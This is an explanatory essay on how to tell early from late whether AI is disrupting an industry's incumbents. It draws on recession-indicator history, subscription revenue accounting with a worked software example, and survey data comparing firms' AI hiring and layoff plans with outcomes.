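# Leading and lagging indicators of AI disruption in an industry

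## What disruption means and what makes an indicator lead or lag

An industry is disrupted when a new technology meets the same need another way and causes a lasting drop in customers, prices or profit for the industry's incumbents, the firms already established when the technology arrives. Digital cameras did this to the makers of photographic film. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, investors have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) will do the same to incumbents in software, banking, customer service and publishing.

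Whether AI has disrupted an industry tends to become fully clear only years later, in the incumbents' accounts. Anyone who has to act sooner, such as an investor or a student choosing a trade, has to rely on indicators. A leading indicator is a measure that tends to turn before the event in question, a lagging indicator after it, and a coincident indicator at about the same time.

### What does not count as disruption

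AI disrupts an industry when it lets newcomers or customers do the incumbents' work for less, so that the incumbents lose business or have to cut their prices. If incumbents instead use AI to do the same work at lower cost and keep the savings, their profits rise, even if the whole industry uses AI. Adoption figures cannot distinguish these outcomes because they count AI users and do not measure who keeps the savings.

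An industry can cut jobs while its profits grow, as the six largest American banks have done. They cut their combined staff by about 10,600 in 2025, to 1.09 million, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cut 5,000 Jobs in Most Profitable Quarter* (2026) reports that they cut more than 5,000 further jobs in the first quarter of 2026 while earning $47.3 billion. All six gave AI some of the credit for the cuts, the Miami Herald reported. Profits were still growing in the third quarter, when JPMorgan Chase earned $15.3 billion, up from $14.4 billion a year earlier, and Citigroup's profit rose 40%, according to Sweet (2026), in *Big banks post strong Q3 profits, but warn higher rates and inflation*. Some of that profit came from trading in volatile markets, which is poor evidence about the security of lending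 and deposits, so these results don't prove that AI won't disrupt banks.

But their shares fell, with the KBW Nasdaq Bank Index down more than 8% in the three months to mid-October. Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about interest rates and geopolitics as well as AI disruption. A Barclays analyst thought the selling was driven "more by fear than fundamentals". Staff numbers, profits and share prices thus gave conflicting readings of the same industry within a single year.

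The failure of one firm is also weak evidence of disruption. A company can fail because of debt or bad management while its rivals pick up its customers, so the incumbents as a group lose nothing. Every incumbent can also survive a disruption but end up smaller and less profitable. A measure of disruption should therefore cover all the incumbents, including any that fail.

### Where the terms come from

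The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from the study of recessions. Geoffrey Moore (1983) recounts in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* that after the US recovery from the Great Depression broke off in 1937, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, which statistics would best indicate the end of the new slump. Two of its economists, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns, answered in six weeks with a list of 71 series, chosen from 487 monthly and quarterly ones.

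Most of the work was in setting dates. Mitchell and Burns (1961), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, a reprint of their 1938 bulletin, explain that they first had to date past revivals and recessions. They read the trade and financial press for contemporary opinions, checked those opinions against the statistics, and picked a provisional month for each turn in the economy. Then they found the month in which each series had turned, looked at where those months clustered, and revised the provisional date. They could then count how many months a series had led or lagged these "reference dates".

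They thought an ideal indicator would cover at least half a century, turn the same interval ahead of every revival, and show no erratic movements in between. They found no such indicator. The intervals varied from one cycle to the next, and every long series that usually led had sometimes lagged. They concluded that it was unsafe to rely on any one series, or on a few.

Moore sorted twenty-one series into three groups in 1950. The leading group included share prices, new orders for durable goods, building contracts and the length of the factory workweek. The coincident group included employment and national output, and the lagging group included retail sales and personal income. He had drawn up the list from data ending in 1938, and he later tested it on the six recessions between 1948 and 1975. At the peaks before those recessions, 89% of the leading group's turns came early, compared with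 80% in the older data. That is a good result, since a list picked for its past record usually does worse on new data. Some individual series did become less useful, though. Mitchell and Burns had used the production of inner tubes, which tracked car sales and tyre repairs until tubeless tyres were introduced.

The Conference Board, a business research group, now publishes monthly successors to these lists. Its Leading Economic Index combines ten series, including the S&P 500 share index, factory orders, building permits and weekly hours in manufacturing. The Conference Board (2026) gives the index's typical lead as around seven months. Payroll employment is in a separate coincident index, along with income, sales and industrial production.

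### No lead without a date

A series leads or lags only relative to a dated event. The unemployment rate, for example, led the start of the 2007–2009 recession and lagged its end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* notes that unemployment rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% by December, when the economy peaked. After the economy reached its trough in June 2009, unemployment kept rising until October.

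Since 1978 an NBER committee has officially dated US recessions by identifying the months in which economic activity peaks and bottoms out. It defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it applies no fixed formula. The committee deliberately waits until no doubt remains about a turn, so its announcements have come between four and 21 months afterward. It announced the December 2007 peak a year later, deep into the recession.

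No committee announces the month in which the disruption of an industry, such as travel agencies, began. Suppose that an industry's shares fall in March, its firms stop hiring in June, and their revenue first drops two years later. Hiring is a leading indicator for an analyst who dates disruption from the fall in revenue, but a lagging one for an analyst who dates it from the fall in shares. Both analysts can report impressive records, but their results are not comparable.

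### Stating a claim that can be checked

The remedy is to do the committee's work in advance, one industry at a time. "AI is disrupting banking" is too vague to test because it fits almost any outcome. A testable claim specifies the firms, the measure, the size of the loss, the date and the comparison. The table gives a made-up example about American retail banks.

| Part of the claim | Example | Mistake it prevents |
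|---|---|---|
| Which firms | The six largest US banks on 31 December 2026, including any that later merge or fail | Choosing the casualties afterwards |
| Which measure | Their combined share of US household deposits | Letting trading profits hide a loss of customers |
| What size of loss | At least three percentage points | Mistaking ordinary yearly movement for disruption |
| By what date | 31 December 2029, with no recovery during 2030 | Waiting until something turns up |
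| Compared with what | The same banks in 2023–2026, and banks whose customers make little use of AI services | Blaming AI for the effect of interest rates |

The three points are only an illustration. A real threshold should be based on how much the share has moved in ordinary years. The last row is the hardest to fill in and the one people most often omit, but it is necessary because disruption is a loss *caused by* the new technology. If households moved their deposits into money-market funds because interest rates rose, the banks would have lost customers for a reason other than AI.

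Once the claim has this form, someone can attach a probability to it and find out later how good the estimate was.

### False alarms and missed events

Analysts can then also score the indicators by lead time, false alarms and missed events. Lead time is the interval between a signal and the event it signals. A false alarm is a signal with no event after it within a period stated in advance. A missed event is one with no signal before it.

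An index built from Moore's eight leading series fell around each of the six recessions of 1948–1975 and also in three periods without a recession (1951–52, 1962–63 and 1966–67), so three of its nine signals were false alarms. It turned down four to sixteen months before five of the recessions, but four months after the peak of November 1973, so it gave no advance warning of the other one. The usable warning was somewhat shorter than these lead times, because a peak in any series is visible only after the series has been falling for a while. Moore also points out that growth slowed in all three false-alarm periods. An analyst who had defined the event as a slowdown instead of a recession would have counted those three signals as successes.

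Indicators that miss fewer events tend to give more false alarms. Moore's leading series missed only 6% of the economy's turns, while his lagging series missed 27% of them after 1948. The leading series' greater sensitivity also made them more prone to movements that matched no turn in the economy.

The Conference Board's leading index gave a long false alarm between 2022 and 2024. It peaked in February 2022, according to the Institute for Policy Innovation's *Will a Reliable Recession Indicator Become Unreliable* (2023). On 21 July 2022, the Conference Board (2022) called a US recession around the end of that year and early the next "now likely", although its coincident index had risen 1.2% over the previous six months. In December, the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Declined Again in November* (2022) moved the expected start to about the beginning of 2023 and put the end around mid-year.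 In early February 2023, the Conference Board (2023) still took the index as a sign of recession, now within the next twelve months.

After the twelve months had passed, the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (January 2024) still mentioned a risk of recession. On 20 February 2024 the Conference Board stopped signalling a recession for the first time since the summer of 2022, Reuters' *Leading Economic Index no longer signals US recession* (2024) reported. The index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row, but six of its ten components had made positive contributions over the previous half-year. In December 2024, after the first monthly rise in more than two years, the Conference Board (2024) repeated that the index no longer pointed to an impending recession. The NBER's list of turning points, as revised in October 2025, has no peak after February 2020. The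 NBER committee has never taken more than twelve months to announce a peak, so a recession that began in 2022 or 2023 would be on the list.

It is a little unclear when the alarm ended, because the Conference Board publishes both a mechanical rule and its own forecast. The current rule signals a recession only when the index is falling at an annual rate of more than 4.3% over six months and its components are weakening on balance. In October 2023 the rule gave no signal, but the Conference Board still expected weakness. *Leading Economic Index May 2025* (2025) reported a recession signal, and by the following month the Conference Board (2025) was counting a third in a row, but both times it declined to forecast a recession. Its coincident index then grew in the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Scoring the rule and the forecaster's judgement separately avoids crediting one with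 the other's successes.

Opinions differ on how unusual the failure was. Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm quoted by Business Insider, said the index had finally "cried wolf" after a perfect record. The firm suspected that the pandemic had distorted the index, with too much weight on goods and too little on services. That is plausible, since five of the ten components measure manufacturing or housebuilding. However, Haver Analytics' *Composite Index Of Leading Indicators* (2023) cites studies in which nearly half of the peaks that such indexes predicted were false signals. Much of the gap probably comes from how each side defines a signal. The perfect record covers only steep and persistent declines, and a looser definition includes many more failures.

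### Why decisions turn before sales

Mitchell and Burns recorded which series moved first but said much less about why. The economist Tjalling Koopmans complained that they studied the economy like "a mysterious volcano", a passage quoted in Financial Advisor's *Blame History, Not Biden, for Making Recession Calls So Hard*. His complaint matters more for industries than for recessions, because an analyst of AI and banking has no series of past cycles to study and so needs a reason to expect one measure to move before another.

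Some measures lead because they reflect decisions about the future. An employer who hires a graduate commits to years of wages based on the work she expects to have. Firms also build offices and order equipment for the demand they expect, and shareholders pay today for profits that may be a decade away. Hiring, investment and share prices can therefore move within weeks when these people change their minds about AI. This quarter's sales, by contrast, follow from choices customers made earlier, often under contracts with a year or more left to run. Employers also tend to cut hours before they cut staff, which fits Moore's finding that the factory workweek was a leading indicator and employment a coincident one. Similarly, hiring plans should change before payroll counts do.

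Decisions about the future can also be mistaken. In July 2022 the Conference Board attributed the fall in its index largely to pessimistic consumers, falling share prices and weaker factory orders. The recession that those consumers and investors feared did not come. Sales figures are less exposed to this error, but rising prices can hide a drop in the quantity sold. Moore found that retail sales, which he had classified as a lagging indicator in 1950, rarely lagged after 1948. In some of the milder recessions they did not fall at all, because rising prices kept the dollar total growing.

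## Revenue: why it can keep growing while an industry loses ground

An incumbent can lose a large part of its future business while its revenue is still growing, because sales follow from earlier decisions. This delay has several causes, which often affect the same firm at once.

### Why revenue falls late

The longest delays come from multi-year contracts. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal work. Its subscriptions typically last three years, and it reported a renewal rate of 98% in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024 (ServiceNow, 2025). A customer who signs in January and decides in March that an AI product would do the job better will normally keep paying for almost three more years. Only about a third of such customers have to decide whether to renew in any one year.

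Under accounting rules, a seller that collects the whole price in advance records revenue only as it delivers the service. Deloitte's *Chapter 15 — Disclosure*, part of its guide to the US revenue standard, gives the example of a two-year magazine subscription bought for $24 on 1 April. By 31 December the publisher has delivered nine issues and recorded $9. It will record the other $15 over the next 15 months, even if it never sells another subscription.

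When a contract expires, the cost of switching supplier may keep the customer from leaving. A company that replaces its payroll software has to move years of records, rebuild the connections to its other systems, retrain staff and perhaps run both products for a while. If this costs more than the new product would save in two or three years, the company renews, even though it would choose the new product if it were starting from scratch. High renewal rates can therefore reflect the cost of leaving more than satisfaction with the product. If AI makes it cheaper to move data and rebuild software connections, customers could leave much faster than past renewal rates suggest.

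A supplier can also raise prices for customers who can't easily leave. According to Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, ServiceNow customers who renew without buying more face price rises of 10% to 15%, while those who add more than 10% in new spending can often avoid them. So a customer who has stopped buying more can still add to ServiceNow's revenue growth. That growth may not last, since each price rise makes the alternatives more attractive.

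Firms can also grow by buying other firms. According to MarketBeat (2026), ServiceNow's purchase of Moveworks, an AI company, added one percentage point to the growth in contracted revenue it reported for the last quarter of 2025. That is a small part of the total growth of about 21%, but a firm that keeps buying others can keep growing for years while its original business shrinks. Many companies publish "organic" growth, which leaves out acquisitions and is the better figure to use here. Adding up all the incumbents' revenue doesn't solve the problem, because the total also rises when they buy the newcomers.

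Finally, growth in total demand can hide a falling share. Suppose an incumbent has sales of 50 in a market of 100. The market grows 30% a year and the incumbent's sales grow 10%. After three years the market is about 220 and the incumbent's sales are about 67, so its share has dropped from 50% to 30% even though its revenue has risen by a third. American newspapers' revenue likewise kept growing for years after readers could get news online. A falling share is not yet disruption in the sense used here, because the incumbent may have lost no customers and cut no prices. The falling share becomes dangerous when the market stops growing and newcomers can expand only by taking the incumbent's customers.

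### A worked example

A hypothetical software firm illustrates the size of the delay. It has recurring revenue (the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force on a given date) of 300. Its contracts last three years, so a third of them come up for renewal each year. In a normal year, customers renew 90% of the expiring contracts by value, the firm adds 40 in new sales, and the price of every continuing contract rises by 7%.

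Then a cheaper AI product appears. The renewal rate falls to 70%, then 55%, then 40%, and new sales halve to 20 a year.

In the first year, contracts worth 200 continue because they are not up for renewal. Customers renew 70 of the remaining 100. The price rise increases the resulting 270 to 289, and new sales bring the total to 309. Recurring revenue has grown by 3%, even though the firm lost three times as much business at renewal as usual and its new sales halved.

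| | Normal year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring revenue at start | 300 | 300 | 309 | 301 |
| Renewal rate on expiring contracts | 90% | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Business lost at renewal | 10 | 30 | 46 | 60 |
| Remaining business after the price rise | 310 | 289 | 281 | 258 |
| New sales | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recurring revenue at end | 350 | 309 | 301 | 278 |
| The same without any price rises | 330 | 290 | 267 | 233 |
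| Revenue recorded during the year | 325 | 304 | 305 | 289 |

Without disruption, the firm would have reached 350 after one year and about 456 after three. Outsiders never see those figures, but they do see growth fall from the high teens to 3%. At this stage, a sharp slowdown is often the only sign of disruption in its revenue figures, and it has many possible causes.

The revenue in the firm's yearly accounts starts to fall even later. If customers sign and leave evenly through the year, this recorded revenue is roughly the average of recurring revenue at the start and end of the year. Assuming the year before the AI product arrived was normal, recorded revenue was about 276 that year. It then rises by 10%, to 304, in the same year that renewals drop from 90% to 70%. In the second year it is flat. It first falls in the third year, two years after the renewal rate dropped, and by then customers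 are renewing only 40% of expiring contracts.

Price rises hide much of the decline. Without them, recurring revenue would have fallen in the first year and been down 22% after three years, instead of 7%.

Contract length matters even more. If every contract lasted one year and customers made the same choices, a 70% renewal rate would cut recurring revenue from 300 to about 245 by the end of the first year, a drop that would be hard to miss.

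The example is simplified. Real firms can raise prices mid-contract only if the contract allows it, and a firm that is losing customers may have to offer discounts instead. Revenue would fall sooner if the firm couldn't raise prices or had to discount.

### Sales measures that turn sooner

Bookings are the value of the contracts a firm signs in a period, regardless of when it records the revenue. In the example, the contracts signed in the first year are worth about 95 a year, 30% less than the 136 signed in a normal year, while recorded revenue is still rising. The accounting standard does not require companies to publish bookings, so analysts often have to look for them in investor presentations or results calls.

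Bookings are easy to misread. If a firm reports total contract value, a three-year contract counts three times as much as a one-year contract at the same annual price, so the firm can raise its bookings by offering discounts for longer commitments. It can also persuade customers to renew early, which shifts bookings from a later quarter into the current one. Counting only the annual value of each contract avoids the first problem, and adding up bookings over a full year reduces the second.

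#### Remaining performance obligations

Remaining performance obligations are the revenue that customers have contracted for but the firm has not yet recorded. Publicly traded US companies must disclose the total in the notes to their accounts, along with when they expect to record the revenue. Many software companies also publish the part due within twelve months, usually called "current" remaining performance obligations. The total grows when a firm signs more business than it records as revenue, so a fall in signings shows up in the total well before it shows up in revenue.

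However, the rule lets companies leave out contracts with an original length of a year or less, and some fees that depend on usage. They must also leave out any amount that the customer can cancel without penalty. Deloitte explains that a two-year software contract that the customer can end on 90 days' notice, with a refund, counts as a three-month contract. So the measure misses the customers who could leave soonest. It can also fall without any loss of customers if buyers who are unsure about AI start asking for one-year contracts instead of three-year ones.

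Exchange rates and acquisitions also distort revenue growth. ServiceNow (2026) reported that contracted revenue due within twelve months grew by 25% over the year to December 2025. Growth was 21% at constant exchange rates, and would have been about 20% without the acquisition of Moveworks. About a fifth of the reported growth therefore came from exchange rates and the acquisition, not from customers buying more.

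Remaining performance obligations also vary with the season. Snowflake, which rents out data storage and analysis, reported $9.77 billion of them at the end of January 2026 (Snowflake, 2026). A quarter later the figure had fallen 6% to $9.21 billion (Snowflake, 2026), although revenue from its main product had risen from $1.23 billion to $1.33 billion. The $9.21 billion was still 38% more than a year earlier. Snowflake lists the timing of renewals, average contract length and seasonality among the factors that affect the figure, so comparing it with the same quarter of the previous year is safer than comparing it with the quarter before.

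#### Renewal rates and net revenue retention

Whether a renewal rate shows that customers are cutting back depends on how the company defines it. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes the definition ServiceNow used in 2014. It divided the yearly contract value of lost customers by the value of all contracts that customers had either renewed or let lapse, and subtracted the result from 100%. Only a customer who left completely counted as a loss, so one who renewed but cut its user licences from 1,000 to 600 did not lower the rate.

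This is a serious weakness when judging AI's effect, because AI could plausibly hurt software firms by reducing the number of people who need a licence. A renewal rate defined this way could stay at 98% while customers cut their spending severely.

The reported renewal rate also depends on which contracts a firm counts. In the first year of the worked example, customers renew 70% of the contracts that expire. If the firm measured its losses against all its contracts, including the two thirds that were not up for renewal, it would report 90% for that year, compared with 97% in a normal one.

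Net revenue retention reflects the smaller renewals. It is this year's revenue from last year's customers, as a percentage of what they paid last year. A figure above 100% means that growth in spending by existing customers has more than offset the loss of those who left. In the example it drops from 103% in a normal year to 96%, then 91%, then 86%, so the decline is visible in the first year. Price rises still inflate the figure, which would be 90% in the first year without them.

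Some versions also react slowly. Snowflake takes the customers on contracts who were using its platform in the first month of a two-year period, and divides their product revenue in the second year by that in the first. Customers who leave count as zero from then on, but one who leaves in the final month still contributes eleven months of revenue to the second year, so a sudden loss takes up to a year to show fully. Snowflake's rate was 126% in April 2026, a point higher than in January.

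#### New customers and volume

New sales are a good place to look for an early signal of disruption, provided enough of them go to customers who are new to the firm. Sales to these customers can change at once, because they have no contract to wait out and no old system to leave. In the last quarter of 2025, ServiceNow signed 244 deals that each added more than $1 million of yearly contract value, but only nine were with new customers, MarketBeat reported. Its large deals therefore reveal little about what a buyer with no existing system would choose. The small number of new customers doesn't show that ServiceNow was struggling to attract them, since it already sells to many of the largest organisations.

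New sales are also volatile. They fall when customers freeze budgets in a downturn or when a firm cuts its sales staff. A weak quarter means little by itself, and a weak year at one firm may only mean that its rivals are selling better. There is more reason to worry if new sales keep falling at most incumbents while newcomers' sales grow.

Separating volume from price also helps, as the worked example showed. Volume might mean licences, transactions, calls handled or pages printed. Where a firm doesn't publish it, an analyst can estimate the change in volume by subtracting the announced price rise from revenue growth, after removing the effects of exchange rates and acquisitions. If revenue from existing contracts grew 5% and prices rose 7%, customers bought about 2% less. The estimate is rough because large customers negotiate their own prices, and it doesn't work when a firm changes what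 it charges for, such as moving from a fee per user to a fee per task.

#### Definitions differ between firms

Most of these measures have no standard definition. Ordway Labs (2023), a seller of billing software, looked at 136 publicly traded software companies and found that only 69 defined annual recurring revenue and only 40 reported it as a key measure in their annual reports. KeyBank has collected the retention figures that software companies published when they went public. Some companies counted customers and others counted revenue. Some reported only losses, while others offset losses with extra spending by remaining customers. A firm reporting 95% retention under one definition may be losing more business than a firm reporting 90% under another.

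The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, considered a rule for company-defined financial measures in general. Its staff asked for comments, and FASB's *Financial KPIs for Business Entities* (2025) records broad agreement among the 37 responses that such measures are not comparable between firms, though some respondents thought they were comparable enough. The staff had left out "non-financial" measures, including customer losses and subscriber numbers, so a new rule might not have covered some of the most useful ones. The board dropped the idea in June 2026, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 24 Meeting* (2026).

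For now, the change in one firm's figure over several years is more informative than the gap between two firms. Managers rarely drop a figure that is improving, so a firm that changes its definition or stops publishing a measure deserves a closer look, though it may have a good reason.

### When revenue moves quickly

Revenue can fall quickly where long contracts don't delay the decline. Customers can end a monthly subscription within weeks. Chegg, a homework-help service that relied on monthly subscriptions, reported weaker sign-ups within six months of ChatGPT's release. Online advertisers can cut their budgets within a day. Pay-per-use revenue falls as soon as usage does. Snowflake records most of its revenue as customers use computing power and storage, whatever the length of their contracts, so it loses revenue in the same quarter that a customer moves work elsewhere.

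In industries without long contracts, revenue can start to fall as early as hiring does, so an analyst who waits for other signals may lose time with no benefit. Price rises, acquisitions and growing demand can still hide lost business, since they can raise revenue with or without contracts. Some subscribers also keep paying for a service they have stopped using, so it may be worth tracking usage too.

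Revenue that responds quickly to changes in demand also gives more false alarms. Customers who pay by use cut back when they want to save money, and advertisers cut back in downturns. Snowflake, which charges by use, warns that use in one period does not necessarily indicate future use.

If a firm's monthly customers are leaving for an AI product and its three-year customers are not, the three-year customers may be staying only because their contracts have not ended. This comparison is suggestive at best, because monthly customers are often small businesses, which can switch more easily and go out of business more often.

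### Official statistics

Government statistics use the same definitions for every firm in an industry, but they are slow. The US Census Bureau surveys service companies every quarter and publishes the full results more than two months after the quarter ends. It revises them when late responses arrive, and again when it brings the quarterly figures into line with larger surveys, so a first estimate that shows a small fall may turn into a small rise. New firms enter the figures only after the statisticians have identified them. The most complete count, the Economic Census, takes place only every five years.

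A bigger problem for judging disruption is how the statistics sort firms into industries. The North American system gives each place of business one industry code, based on its main activity. A company whose AI drafts contracts for small businesses would probably count as a software publisher, although it competes with law firms. Revenue in legal services would weaken, and that industry's figures wouldn't show where the work had gone. If a company's staff instead start drafting contracts with a general chatbot the company already pays for, the law firm loses revenue and no competitor records a matching gain.

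The opposite error is also possible. If statisticians classify an AI company under the same industry code as the software firms it is replacing, the industry's total revenue can grow quickly while every incumbent shrinks. An analyst studying incumbents has to add up the revenue of named firms, and can use official figures to check whether total demand was rising or falling.

### What finance executives report

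Revenue may also respond slowly to the benefits of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 executives, most of them chief financial officers, conducted by economists from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026) describes the sample. Between 11 November and 8 December 2025, 602 members of a long-running panel responded. Another 132 executives, drawn from two business networks and Duke's alumni, responded by mid-January 2026. The firms covered 48 states and every major industry outside farming and government, and the median firm had 118 employees. The response rate was 24% for the whole panel and 45% for members who had recently been active.

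The economists measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked executives how much AI had changed output per worker, which gives the perceived gain. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the employment change from the revenue change to get an implied gain. The executives chose from bands, such as an increase of 1% to 5%, and the economists used the midpoint of each band.

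The average perceived gain for 2025 was 1.8%, and the average implied gain was 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected 3.0% and 1.8%, respectively. The median for both measures was zero in 2025, so a minority of firms accounted for the average gains.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue, along with quality improvements that sales figures do not yet capture. Firms first spend time experimenting and reorganising, and the extra sales arrive later, as economists have found with earlier technologies. As evidence, they note that in all four sectors they studied, the gains executives perceived for 2025 are close to the implied gains expected for 2026. John Graham, a co-author, told Fortune (2026) that AI is "not really hitting the top line yet in full force".

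Another explanation is that executives overstate what AI has done. Those who approved the spending on AI have a reason to believe it worked, and it is easier to believe that work got faster than to identify extra sales. The paper lists respondents' optimism among the limits of survey data. Other surveys also find small effects. The Atlanta Fed, the central banks of Britain and Germany, and Macquarie University put the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 69% of the businesses used AI, but roughly nine in ten saw no measurable effect on productivity or jobs, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* (2026). These answers are also executives' opinions, so they can't settle whether the minority who report gains are right.

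In the Duke and Federal Reserve figures, the gap between perceived and implied gains is 1.2 percentage points in 2025 and again in the forecast for 2026. Either a one-year delay with steadily growing gains or a constant exaggeration of 1.2 points would produce this pattern. The match between perceived gains in 2025 and implied gains in 2026 is weaker evidence of a delay than it looks, because the 2026 numbers are forecasts that the same people made in the same survey. The implied gains come from the executives' own estimates of AI's share in revenue and employment changes, although Fortune described them as coming from actual revenue and employment data. The panel has a good record of forecasting total sales, but estimating how much of those sales AI caused is a different and harder task.

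If every firm in an industry uses the same tools and competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, output per worker will rise but revenue will never catch up. The survey also covers only existing firms, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out new companies built around AI.

Repeating the survey would distinguish between some of these explanations. If revenue was only delayed, the same firms should report at the end of 2026 that AI has raised their revenue per worker by about 1.8%. If the figure stays near 0.6% and the executives still perceive gains of 3%, either the executives are overstating the gains or their customers are receiving them. Data on prices would help show which.

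## Hiring plans: an early signal that often overshoots

Employers who suspect that AI will soon do part of the work, but aren't sure, tend to cut hiring before they cut staff. They can start by not replacing the next person who resigns. An unfilled vacancy causes little trouble beyond some overtime or slower work, and the employer can advertise the job again if AI disappoints. Dismissals are much harder to undo, because the employer pays severance, loses what those people knew, and has to recruit and train replacements if the decision was wrong.

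Dismissals may come much later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do the same with AI, the dismissals will come when weak demand could explain them just as well.

### How a small cut in staff becomes a large cut in hiring

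Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff and 150 leave each year. It normally hires 150 replacements to stay the same size. If its managers decide that 950 people can do the work, they hire only 100. Hiring falls by a third, headcount falls by 5%, and the firm dismisses nobody.

The contrast is sharper in the early months. The 50 missing hires come to about four a month, so after one month hiring is already down by a third but headcount is only 0.4% lower. An outsider could not tell such a small drop in headcount from ordinary variation.

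How far hiring falls when a firm cuts staff depends on how many people normally leave. If 300 people left a firm of 1,000 each year, a 5% cut in staff over a year would reduce hiring by only a sixth. If 50 left, hiring would stop altogether. Dividing the drop in hires by total staff gives 5% in both cases, so this measure can be used to compare industries with different turnover. A firm that stops growing also hires less. If 150 people left each year and the firm had been adding 50 staff, it was hiring 200 people, and hiring would drop by a quarter when growth stopped, with no cut in staff.

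Several other causes can produce the same drop in hiring:

| What happens during the year | Sales volume | Leavers | Hires | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100 | 150 | 150 | 1,000 |
| AI lets 950 people do the same work | 100 | 150 | 100 | 950 |
| Customers buy 5% less | 95 | 150 | 100 | 950 |
| Fewer people resign | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

When other employers aren't recruiting, people tend to stay in their jobs, so a general slowdown can reduce hiring even at firms that want as many staff as before. In that case, headcount stays steady. If headcount falls, sales volume per employee shows whether the cause is AI or weak demand. When headcount falls by 5%, sales volume per employee rises by about 5% if AI is doing the work and stays the same if customers are buying less. Firms adjust staff to sales slowly, so the comparison may need a year or more of data.

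A firm that needs fewer people because it uses AI may be increasing its profits, which is not disruption. A firm that has lost customers to a cheaper AI product has lower sales, and its managers could truthfully blame weak demand for the cut in hiring. A survey that covers only hiring cuts caused by a firm's own use of AI would miss this firm. Total hiring plans are therefore worth tracking along with the changes that managers attribute to AI.

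### Plans and outcomes in the New York Fed surveys

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024. Its economists publish the results on a blog, Liberty Street Economics.

Liberty Street Economics' *AI and the Labor Market* (2024) reports that 12% of service firms planning to use AI expected to lay off workers because of it in the next six months. In the same survey, 10% of service firms using AI had already laid off workers. A year later, only 1% of AI-using service firms reported AI layoffs in the previous six months, but 13% expected them in the next six, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 4% had AI layoffs in August 2026.

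Layoffs thus seem to have fallen far short of plans twice, but the plans and the reports cover different months. The August 2024 forecast ran to about February 2025, and the next survey, in August 2025, covered the six months after that. A firm that made all its planned layoffs in November 2024 would correctly have reported none in that survey. This mismatch could explain the whole shortfall only if AI layoffs were common in two successive autumns and winters and rare in the springs and summers that followed. That seems unlikely, but the surveys can't rule it out.

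The percentages also have different bases. The forecasts are shares of the firms that planned to use AI, and the reports are shares of the firms that were using it, a group that grew quickly. Multiplying each figure by the size of its group gives rough shares of all service firms. This assumes that the 13% forecast has the same base as the 12% one.

| Service firms | Share of AI planners or users | Approximate share of all service firms |
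|---|---|---|
| Expected AI layoffs, August 2024 | 12% | 4% |
| Reported AI layoffs, August 2025 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Expected AI layoffs, August 2025 | 13% | 6% |
| Reported AI layoffs, August 2026 | 4% | 2% |
| Expected to hire fewer because of AI, August 2025 | nearly 25% | 11% |
| Reported hiring fewer because of AI, August 2026 | 15% | 9% |

On this basis, layoffs still fell well short of plans, but reductions in hiring nearly matched them. This would make sense if managers can easily leave vacancies open but hesitate to dismiss people. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers one region and includes only two comparisons for layoffs and one for hiring.

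Managers seem to have overestimated how quickly AI would lead to hiring and retraining, as well as job losses. In 2024, 19% of the service firms planning to use AI expected to hire people because of it, and 53% expected to retrain staff. A year later, 11% of the firms using AI had hired more people, and just over a third had retrained staff.

Most firms use AI lightly, which explains the overshoot in hiring plans better than slow adoption does. At the median AI-using service firm in the 2026 New York survey, only 17% of workers used it. Adoption itself has been faster than firms planned. In August 2025, 44% of service firms expected to use AI in the next six months, and a year later 61% were using it. National figures from the US Census Bureau allow a like-for-like comparison, and actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months before, according to Lichtenberg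 (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

The share of AI-using service firms that had hired fewer people because of AI rose from 12% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, while the share that had hired more rose from 11% to about 13%. The surveys don't measure how many people each firm hired or did not hire, so the similar shares don't show that AI had almost no net effect on hiring. AI use also spread over the year, so the share of all service firms hiring fewer people because of AI almost doubled, from about 5% to 9%.

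### Executives' forecasts in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the four-country survey in which about nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on jobs over the past three years. But on average, the executives surveyed expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. American executives forecast a cut of 1.2% and British executives 1.4%, while German and Australian executives expected almost no change.

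Most executives (63%) expected no effect in the next three years, so the forecast depends on a minority. About 18% expected a cut of less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger one. The economists counted each larger cut as 7.5%, so those firms contribute 0.6 percentage points to the average. If the economists had counted each as 10%, the forecast would have been a cut of about 0.9%.

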